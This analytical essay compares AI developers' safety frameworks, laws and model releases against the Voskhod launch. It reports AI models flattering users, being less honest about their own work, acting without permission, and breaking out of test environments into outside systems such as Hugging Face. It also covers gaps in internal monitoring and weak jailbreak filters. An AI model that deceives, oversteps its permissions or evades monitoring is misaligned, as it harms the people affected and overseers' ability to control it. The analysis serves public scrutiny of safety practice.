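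The two columns are similar at the lowest threshold, which covers models that could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its existing protections, including filters at least as robust as its first ones, vetted access, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and security for the model weights.

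Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the industry differ more at the next threshold, where a model could stand in for one of the few specialists able to design a new weapon. Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as its present ones, applied to more kinds of use. For the industry, it says adequate protection would probably mean security around the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND, which is meant to stop most operations by the best state hackers. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following its industry recommendations unilaterally. This is more candid than Korolev was about Voskhod, but Anthropic is still declining to promise the protection it thinks is necessary.

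### What must be ready before internal deployment

The rules for internal deployment are looser, although a model's own developer may give it more freedom and better tools than any customer would.

Anthropic can meet its main public requirement after staff have started using a model. If it determines that a model already in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway AI research than those it has analysed in public, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Its wider Risk Reports, which cover all its public models and the riskiest internal ones, come out every three to six months. Anthropic also reviews models before internal deployment, and its *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on that process. But the policy does not list safeguards that every model must have before staff can use it.

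OpenAI's published framework requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level. In July 2026, one of the company's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has since also required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as its earlier model Sol uses tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. For Astra, it extended this to all tool use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this kind. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, so this is not yet a firm rule.

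In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety cases to large-scale internal deployment of models that reach its thresholds for advanced AI research. This is the closest of the three to a general rule that the argument for safety must come before internal use, though it applies only to that one kind of ability.

### Who decides, and what a rival changes

All three companies make the final decision internally. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make it together. OpenAI's leaders decide on recommendations from an internal advisory group, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Google (2026) says that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the framework's latest version, calls the new governance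 section thin and finds little outside accountability.

Korolev, Voskhod's chief designer, sat on the commission that approved its launch. AI companies have much the same conflict of interest when they decide whether to release their own models. Anthropic has done the most to address this. It shares full Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, lets staff report violations anonymously, and briefs the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose its board. The Trust can also demand an outside review. But Anthropic gives reviewers 30 days to comment and does not yet require them to finish before the board and the Trust consider a report, so reviewers can deliver their findings after the decision has been made.

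A late safeguard does not automatically stop Anthropic from releasing a model. The company describes the targets in its safety roadmap as public goals rather than "hard commitments", and promises to report when it misses them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have no explicit exception for late safeguards, but their own leaders judge whether the safeguards they have are good enough.

All three companies have also made some allowance for competitors. The headline of *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) is accurate but omits the conditions OpenAI attached. OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. These are decent conditions, but OpenAI would decide whether it had met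 them, at a moment when it badly wanted to release something.

Google DeepMind gave itself a vaguer allowance in February 2025, writing that its adoption of its own rules might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. ConductAtlas reports a milder caveat, that the security measures in those rules bring their full benefit only if the whole industry uses them.

Anthropic gives the fullest argument for not waiting. It writes that if one company stopped to build safeguards while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research. The argument has some force, because a pause by one company does not remove the danger from the rest. But every company in a race can make this argument at the same time, each citing the others as its reason not to wait. When Anthropic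 changed its rules to prepare for this situation, it wrote that the situation "has not yet arisen".

The policy requires Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving models that could replace all its researchers or roughly double the pace of AI progress. If it has a clear lead, it must wait until it has a strong safety argument. It must also wait if all its competitors with such models have strong safeguards and its own are worse. It doesn't have to delay in a close race against a careless rival, which is when the temptation to skip a safeguard is greatest.

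If Anthropic relies heavily on its rivals' behaviour to justify going ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report, and the company must explain the comparison. It can also stop when no rule requires it. In November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could catch up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

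### How the rules have changed since 2025

The three companies have revised their frameworks often, so a release has to be judged by the version in force that day. Most of these dates come from the companies' own version histories.

| Date | Company | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 4 February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Version 2.0 |
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic | Version 2.1 added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes and split the one for AI research in two |
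| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI | Version 2 introduced the present High and Critical rules and the allowance for rivals |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic | Version 2.2 excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard must stop |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Version 3.0 added harmful manipulation and the risk of models resisting shutdown |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic | Version 3.0 separated company plans from industry recommendations |
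| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic | Version 3.1 made clear that the company may pause even when no rule requires it |
| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Version 3.1 raised the security standard against misuse and added a governance section |
| 29 April 2026 | Anthropic | Version 3.2 let the Trust request outside reviews |
| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic | Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
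| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic | Version 3.4 revised the threshold for AI research and limited who sees unredacted reports |

Google DeepMind tightened its rules by extending its security standard to cover insiders, whom Anthropic had partly excluded from its own standard a year earlier. OpenAI's change in April 2025 is harder to classify as tighter or looser. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk. The new rule allows the release of a highly capable model if its safeguards are good enough. That could be just as safe, but it depends on a judgement about the safeguards instead of a fixed limit on risk.

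OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it is rewriting the framework again. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company no longer thinks the old text fits the systems it is building. The April 2025 version still appears to be the latest published, so some of OpenAI's strictest current practices are not yet in its framework.

### What the law requires

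California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment. They must also regularly send the state a summary of the risks from internal use of their models, and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. They can be fined up to a million dollars per violation.

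SB 53 does not specify which safeguards a model must have. A developer can face a penalty for breaking a promise in its framework, but it can also rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company could also break its best-known promises without breaking the law, because those promises may not be in the framework that counts in law. Anthropic handles SB 53 in a separate compliance document and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules, and it notes there that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

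New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. From 1 January 2027, developers will have to publish and follow a framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties with fines. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed.

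The code comes closest to a launch rule. A company that signs it agrees to release a model only if it has found the serious risks acceptable, and otherwise to add safeguards or hold the model back. It must also give the EU's AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time of release. But the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, within the code's limits, and does not need the Office's approval to launch.

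These laws mostly require a developer to assess the danger, write down its plans and keep to them. None resembles NASA's rule that a crew must be able to escape at every point in the climb. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that would add outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies and limits on the speed of AI development. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive and has an interest in rules that bind competitors too, but the proposal is also a fair sign of how little the present laws require.

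### A test for the Voskhod pattern

A deployment fits the Voskhod pattern if all four of these statements are true:

1. The developer had judged the safeguard necessary.
2. The safeguard was unfinished when the developer deployed the system.
3. A date or a rival drove the timing.
4. The developer trusted that failure was unlikely.

The best evidence for the first statement is what the developer wrote before it was under pressure to launch. Otherwise a company could pass the test by deleting the requirement the week before a release. Some revisions are reasonable. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of safety tests three days late, disclosed the delay, and lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six, saying that rushed tests were worse. Anthropic's recommendations to the industry should also count as evidence of what it considers necessary, even though it does not promise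 to follow them unilaterally.

A safeguard is missing at release if the developer is still building it or has never switched it on for a particular group of users. A filter that is running at release but that someone beats a month later is weak rather than missing.

The third statement will usually be the hardest to prove, because companies seldom admit that they hurried. Two rivals releasing models in the same week is weak evidence, since they release models often. A launch date set before the safety tests began would be much better evidence, as would a test period cut short to meet that date.

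The fourth statement excludes a developer that expected serious harm and released its model anyway, which would be worse than anything Korolev did. The first statement is usually false of a developer that sincerely believed its model could not cause the harm, as it was of the Shuttle's managers.

Korolev had ordered an escape tower for Voskhod, but it was unfinished when the crew lifted off. He and the State Commission launched anyway to beat Gemini, trusting a type of booster that had flown five times without a failure.

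## Public AI releases checked against the Voskhod pattern

Of the best-known AI releases since early 2025, xAI's Grok 4 comes closest to repeating Korolev's choice, though some of the evidence comes from one anonymous tester. Critics have accused developers of rushing many other models, but often only the safety report was missing at launch. A safety report does not stop anyone from misusing a model, so a late report fits the Voskhod pattern only if a safeguard was late too.

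### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its late report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. In *Gemini 2.5*, Google DeepMind's technology chief, Kavukcuoglu (2025), called the model the company's most intelligent and stressed that it had debuted in first place on LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes.

Google released the model without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model, how it was tested and what the tests found. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, point out that Google had promised such reports at the White House in July 2023 and made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to TIME, Google published a short card 22 days after the release and added detailed test results on 28 April, when the public had been using the model for almost five weeks.

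Kevin Bankston, who advises the Center for Democracy and Technology on AI, saw two possible explanations. Google might not have finished its safety tests, or might have finished them and decided to hold back the results until the full launch. Google said it had tested the model before releasing it. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports that the company also called any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate".

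If Google had finished its tests, the delay kept outsiders uninformed but didn't make the model more dangerous. Otherwise, Google may not have known whether the model needed stronger safeguards.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) suggests that Google did not think it needed complete results on dangerous abilities before the release. Google DeepMind tests its models at intervals. For each dangerous ability, it sets an alert threshold well below the level that would call for stronger safeguards. If a model stays under the alert threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the higher level. Google wrote that its tests of the older Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach that level.

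Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed below all the dangerous levels, but it reached the alert threshold for helping people carry out cyberattacks. In one set of hacking challenges, it solved 10 of the 13 medium ones and 1 of the 13 hard ones. In response, Google planned to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards. It didn't say when it ran the tests behind these results. If it ran them after the release, and the model's abilities had jumped somewhat further, Google would have released a dangerous model without knowing it.

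Rivalry probably hurried the release. Within days, Google opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users and wrote that it wanted to get the model into more people's hands "asap". Tulsee Doshi, who ran the Gemini product, then explained the missing model card by calling the release "experimental", meaning a limited trial before the real launch. That is a weak excuse for a model that anyone could use. Google gave the model to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, only after the release.

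In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promises. Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that they asked the company to count a model as deployed once the public can use it. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks. The lawmakers had the stronger argument, because calling a release experimental does not reduce the number of people who can misuse it.

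The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro does not fit the Voskhod pattern, because Google had not decided that the model needed a safeguard it lacked. Google hurried, and it relied on an inability argument, that the model was not yet dangerous. The Shuttle's managers had similarly relied on their own low estimate of the risk, but Google had much better evidence. Google was also more careful with its next step, Deep Think, a mode in which the model reasons for longer. In its *Gemini 2.5* update that May, it announced that it was taking extra time to test the mode's safety.

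Late reports were common that year. OpenAI published its report on Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long answers, 22 days after launch. It published none for GPT-4.1, saying that the model was not a frontier model. Publishing late does damage even if safeguards are in place, because nobody outside the company can check that they are.

### Grok 4 and its late filters

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, also without a report. When Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, asked the company whether one existed, it did not reply. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless". According to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*, Marks thought Google and OpenAI had at least done some safety testing before their late reports, and that xAI had not. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said this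 was false and that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities, but gave no results.

xAI published the results six weeks after the launch, in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). On a test of practical virology, Grok 4 scored between 60 and 71 per cent depending on the version, compared with an average of 22 per cent for human experts. On a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, it scored 44 to 47 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for experts.

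xAI wrote that because of these abilities it had put filters against biological weapons on all its products, and had done the same for chemical weapons. For hacking it made an inability argument instead, writing that Grok 4 was still weaker than a human professional and that training it to refuse was enough. The company clearly distinguished between dangers that needed a filter and dangers that didn't, and by August it had put biology among those that did.

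But xAI did not write when it switched the filters on. The best evidence is an anonymous post on the forum LessWrong, *xAI’s Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025). Its author tested the model on 10 and 11 July and found that it answered a range of dangerous requests without any jailbreak. On 15 July the author added that xAI had since introduced "rudimentary keyword-based classifiers" that blocked some questions about chemistry, biology and self-harm. If that is right, the public had Grok 4 without these filters for up to six days.

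One outsider's tests cannot fully establish this, because a filter that works badly can look from outside like no filter at all, and would count as weak rather than missing. But the gap may have lasted longer than six days. In August xAI described filters that use an AI model to judge each request, a better method than matching keywords, so the company may still have been building its real safeguard in mid-July.

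The refusal scores in the model card do not help answer this question because they describe the product customers had in August, after at least one round of repairs. xAI reported that Grok 4 answered no more than about 1 per cent of harmful requests, even when testers tried common jailbreaks. Microsoft, which sells access to Grok 4, ran its own tests and found the model less aligned than others it offered, with lower scores on resisting jailbreaks.

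It is also unclear whether xAI had decided that the filters were necessary before it launched. It gave its reasons in the model card dated 20 August, the same date as the risk framework that the card relies on (xAI, 2025). *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that this framework would reduce risk very little. xAI could have decided on the filters in June and written up the decision in August, or it could have decided in mid-July because strangers were posting alarming results. The keyword filters appeared quickly, which is consistent with either explanation.

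xAI advertised Grok 4 as the leader on several benchmarks. Such a lead seldom lasts more than a few months, so xAI may have had a reason to launch quickly, though no leaked schedule shows that a rival drove the date. An earlier version of Grok had publicly praised Adolf Hitler in the same week, and xAI still went ahead with the launch. Korolev, by contrast, stopped for a month when his capsule crashed in Crimea.

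xAI plainly trusted that serious harm was unlikely. It rated the overall risk of misuse as low, partly because governments already work hard to stop the spread of weapons. That is a reasonable thing to take into account, but xAI neither runs those controls nor can strengthen them if its model makes them less effective.

Grok 4 probably fits the Voskhod pattern, at least for its first days. The main doubt is whether xAI had decided by 9 July that the filters were necessary. If it had, it launched knowing they were unfinished, as Korolev did. Otherwise, it arguably did something worse by releasing a model that outperformed virologists at their own work before deciding what safeguards the model needed.

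### A GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users. It also agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, which is dangerous for anyone in a mental health crisis. OpenAI withdrew it within days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a frank account of how this happened. Sycophancy is the researchers' term for a model telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding good answers, and this update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks the new reward and several other changes, which had each looked useful separately, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check.

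The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and most of the small group of users who tried it early liked it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the favourable results and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

OpenAI knew flattery was a problem but had no test for it in its launch process. Its published rules for model behaviour discouraged flattery, and its researchers were studying related issues, but it had not made their work part of the decision to launch. Any comparison with Voskhod is weakest here, because Korolev had ordered an escape tower for the flight, whereas OpenAI had not yet decided that it needed a flattery test before releasing an update.

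OpenAI's account also shows no sign of a deadline or a rival. The company wrote that it went ahead because users liked the model. It had an interest in telling the story that way, but the account is embarrassing enough in other ways to be fairly credible.

Soyuz 1 is a closer parallel. Like Mishin, OpenAI's managers overruled people who correctly sensed that something was wrong, and they lacked the test that would have found the fault.

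Unlike Mishin, OpenAI could undo its mistake. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April, began restoring the old version on Monday, and finished about 24 hours later. The rollback could not help anyone who had already acted on the faulty model's advice, but it limited users' exposure to around five days.

The company also promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them well and the other numbers looked good. It kept that promise in at least one important case seventeen months later.

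### Claude Opus 4 and the narrowed security standard

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Its policy at the time required stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled this out for every earlier model. It had not established that Opus 4 could provide such help, but it could not rule it out, so it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. These included filters for requests about such weapons and tighter security around the model's weights.

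Anthropic had the filters ready before it knew for certain that the model needed them, which is the reverse of the Voskhod pattern. A company that waited for proof would have had some incentive not to look very hard for it.

Anthropic's security standard stopped covering sophisticated insiders on 14 May, eight days before the release of Opus 4. An insider here is someone who already has access to the company's systems, such as an employee recruited by a foreign government. Before the change, Anthropic's rules had treated protection against such people as part of what a model like Opus 4 would need.

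The older wording is the one that counts for the test. It is harder to say whether Anthropic's protection against insiders was unfinished. A company that already met the old standard would have had little reason to change it just then, which suggests that Anthropic either fell short or could not show that it didn't. A more innocent explanation is that people about to certify for the first time that they had met the standard read it closely, and may have concluded that its wording had always required more than they intended.

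Anthropic may also have been right on the substance. Stopping a skilled employee with legitimate access is much harder than stopping an outside criminal, and a thief working for a state may want the technology more than a recipe for a weapon. Still, Google DeepMind later decided the threat was worth including in its own standard.

The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the coming launch prompted the change. Few people would have objected if Anthropic had narrowed the standard in January, or in July after a few months' experience. On security, Opus 4 therefore partly fits the Voskhod pattern. How well it fits depends on whether Anthropic would have met its old standard on 22 May, which outsiders cannot check.

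Anthropic did publish the change, so anyone could compare the two versions. In that respect it behaved considerably better than Soviet officials, who hid the fact that Voskhod had no escape tower. It is a little unfair that publishing also makes Anthropic easier to criticise than a company that never wrote down a security standard.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and weights that nobody can recall

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to make the model less useful to criminals. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for its predecessor.

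Moonshot deserves some credit for giving up part of its model's ability for the sake of safety, and for finishing this before the release. The precaution did not achieve much, though. It doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but the model still solved about two and a half times as many as the one it replaced, so an attacker would clearly prefer the new model.

Leaving material out of the training data makes harmful answers less likely, so it resembles a more reliable booster. The release has no equivalent of the escape tower, because a developer that publishes the weights gives up filters, monitoring and bans. Anyone who downloads the weights can also train the model on the material that Moonshot left out, which costs far less than building a model from scratch.

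OpenAI had faced the same difficulty with one of its own models in July 2025. OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025) reports that the company postponed publishing the weights to run more safety tests. Sam Altman, its chief executive, explained that nobody could take the weights back once they were out. A developer that publishes weights therefore has to get its safeguards right before release, whereas OpenAI could repair GPT-4o after launch because it ran the model itself.

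Kimi K3.1 Pro still fits the Voskhod pattern poorly. There is no sign that Moonshot was still working on a further safeguard it thought necessary. Its one known precaution was finished, and the company accepted the remaining danger. But if the model turns out to need more protection, its unprotected period will never end, while Voskhod's lasted 44 seconds by the best estimate.

### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

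In April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was much better at hacking than its earlier ones, and decided not to offer it to the public. It gave access to selected organisations, including Apple, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software before others had a similar tool. According to MacRumors (2026), access was limited because the model could also exploit the flaws it found.

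On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. About two months had gone by, which is a long time in an industry where a company can lose its lead in a month.

This is the clearest counterexample among the public releases. Anthropic judged that a model with these abilities needed more safeguards before everyone could use it, and withheld it from the public until they were ready rather than trusting that nobody would misuse it. If Korolev had done the same, he would have kept Komarov's crew on the ground and continued flying dogs and dummies until Kartukov delivered the escape tower.

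Staged access also had advantages for Anthropic. A model too dangerous to sell is good publicity, and the partners were large companies that any AI developer would like as customers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* in June 2026. The group found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding them. So Anthropic had a sound reason for caution besides these advantages.

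Staged access still leaves an uncovered interval inside the programme, because the selected organisations had a powerful hacking tool before the safeguards for general use existed. Any of them could have had a careless employee or a thief on its network. Anthropic reduced the number of people it had to trust, which is a safeguard of a kind, though weaker than a filter that works on everybody.

OpenAI took a similar course with GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the slowdown on 7 August and suggested that no frontier developer had slowed a release over a model's hacking ability before. On 18 August OpenAI also announced a pause in some of its model work, despite considerable competitive pressure. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had insisted only days earlier that its own safety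 measures were good enough for it to carry on, and that both companies were preparing to go public.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, after strengthening its protections against harmful hacking. OpenAI said that, with the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the company first released it only to businesses, to give them time to fix their weaknesses.

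The delay that Axios reported lasted less than four weeks. That may have been enough, since OpenAI was probably far along with the protections by August, but the company itself set the standard and decided it had been met. On the evidence so far, GPT-6 Astra counts against the Voskhod pattern. That conclusion would have to change if the protections turned out to have been still half-built on 3 September.

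### GPT-6.1 Astra, the release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, soon after GPT-6 Astra, but cancelled the release on 28 September. Zeff (2026) first reported the cancellation in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, after interviewing Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems.

The new model could complete harder tasks from start to finish without help, and it wrote better. But Jain told Zeff that it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. Jain said it was also worse about going ahead with tasks without asking permission, and that it sometimes turned to outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

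News outlets disagreed about whether OpenAI had cancelled the model or only postponed it. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) called it a delay and quoted Jain as saying the version "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed it would not release the model. "Cancelled" is the better word, because Zeff reports that the company planned to work on the safety of later models instead of fixing this one.

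OpenAI stopped a launch that was at most a few weeks away because the model missed its standard, even though it had strong rivals. After the GPT-4o episode, it had promised to treat deception as a reason to block a launch, and it did so here. The decision is good evidence that a leading AI company can give up a release date for safety.

The GPT-6.1 Astra case is weaker evidence that an AI company would wait for a missing safeguard, because the model failed by behaving badly in tests. That failure is more like the crash of the capsule in Crimea. Korolev stopped for that too, but he still flew without an escape tower. Mythos worked very well and Anthropic held it back anyway, so it is better evidence of whether AI companies behave better than OKB-1.

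OpenAI also gave up less by cancelling than Korolev would have by waiting. Its customers still had GPT-6 Astra, and MacRumors reported that the company was rolling out versions of GPT-6.2 by late November. Korolev had no other spacecraft that could carry three people before Gemini flew.

Outside experts mostly welcomed the decision, but several objected in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that it had been voluntary. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford wanted independent oversight of such choices and warned that training a model to do better on the tests it had failed would not necessarily fix the underlying problem. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought it odd that anyone debated the matter, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Baronchelli added that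 OpenAI had published too little for outsiders to judge how likely the model was to cause harm.

### The releases compared

These cases are not a fair sample of all AI releases. Companies announce when they hold a model back for safety, because it makes them look responsible, but they have no reason to announce that a filter was unfinished on launch day. xAI's gap became public only because someone happened to test Grok 4 in its first two days and kept checking. There are probably more unknown cases like Grok 4 than like Mythos.

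The table lists the AI systems in order of release and gives the most likely answer for each part of the test. GPT-6.1 Astra comes last because OpenAI never released it.

| Release | What was missing or in doubt | Had the developer judged it necessary? | Was it unfinished at release? | Did a date or rival drive the timing? | Did the developer trust that failure was unlikely? | Voskhod pattern? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
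| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | A safety report | Yes, but a report is not a safeguard | Yes | Probably | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | A test for flattery | No | Yes | No sign of it | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Security against skilled insiders | Yes, until eight days before | Possibly | Possibly | Probably | In part |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | Filters for questions about weapons | Probably | Probably, for up to six days | Probably | Yes | Probably |
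| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Safeguards for general use | Yes | Yes, so Anthropic limited access | No | No | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Protections against hacking | Yes | Apparently not, after a delay | No, OpenAI slowed down | No | No |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Any control over the published weights | No sign of it | Moonshot never planned any, as far as is known | Unclear | Unclear | No |
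| GPT-6.1 Astra, cancelled September 2026 | Honest behaviour within the user's permission | Yes | Yes, so OpenAI cancelled the release | No | No | No |

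## AI used inside the laboratories before its safeguards are complete

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but cancelling a release does not stop a developer from using the model internally. By mid-July 2026, Anthropic's staff were using an unreleased model that the company calls Model 2. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that they "heavily used" it to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work.

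Keeping a model inside the company removes some dangers. Its users are vetted employees, so strangers can't ask it how to make a virus. But internal agents may work on the things the company most needs to protect, including its code and the training of its next models. Outsiders are also less likely to notice a missing safeguard, because they can't test an internal model the way an outsider could test Grok 4 and expose the gap in its filters.

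### Safeguards that were switched off

Alan Chan, a research fellow at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in Washington on 29 September 2026 that "internal safeguards have not been deployed" on models inside the laboratories. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that Chan also said these models had not necessarily gone through much safety testing. Chan thought running them with their hacking safeguards off was "potentially a factor" in recent incidents, but did not say which incidents he meant.

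Chan and a GovAI colleague, Sam Manning, had published a paper the day before with co-authors including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The paper warns that AI could soon speed up its own development. Chan made the remark about missing safeguards at the briefing, so it can't be attributed to Pachocki or Clark.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both confirmed part of this. OpenAI said its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the test in which its models broke into Hugging Face, and its monitoring failed to flag what they were doing. Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' computer systems during hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test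 environment was set up wrongly and had access.

Developers have a good reason to switch safeguards off for such tests, because they can't measure how well a model can hack if something stops it from trying. Engineers similarly fire a rocket engine at full thrust on the ground, which is sensible as long as the test stand holds. These tests depended in the same way on the isolation of the computers, which failed.

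Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to problems with isolation, and also to Claude's motivated reasoning and its willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had described both tendencies in documents about earlier models, so it knew about them before the incidents.

One of the four incidents was a break-in in January 2026. Anthropic found it only in August, because its first search had missed the relevant records, and by then the discovery could do little for the victim. Anthropic then made a thorough search of about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

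These incidents only partly support Chan, because they happened in tests, and staff who use a model for ordinary work may have more protection. There is some evidence about ordinary work too. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report, lists a case in which unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring. The research group METR found that OpenAI's monitoring was incomplete while agents were running, and estimated that it could cover only 75 to 94 per cent of internal traffic from the stronger models, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

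### OpenAI's protections at each stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides the company's protections, from training to release, into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment.

During research, OpenAI relies first on containment. 日本時事新聞 reports that it trains models in sealed computing environments without an internet connection, and that the work stops automatically if its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Once staff start using a model, OpenAI tests its alignment and watches its behaviour closely. For outside users, it adds protections against large-scale misuse.

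It makes sense to rely first on containment and later on monitoring. Nobody knows how a half-trained model will behave, so the safest course is to isolate it. Staff later need it to work with real files and tools, so they loosen the containment and rely more on monitoring. The danger lies in this transition. If the model leaves or breaks out of its sealed environment before the monitoring works, neither safeguard covers it during a period that customers never see.

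EconoTimes reports that OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face break-in that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models. The company had evidently trusted isolation too much. The November account is also OpenAI's description of its own current practice, so it is poor evidence of what protected earlier models. The company's pauses in training are more persuasive, because they delayed its work. Gioino reports that OpenAI paused training for the second time in three months after another model escaped from a test environment in September.

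### The inability argument

A developer with incomplete safeguards can still argue that its models are not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. An outside review of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report found that this limited capability was the main reason to think the company's models were safe.

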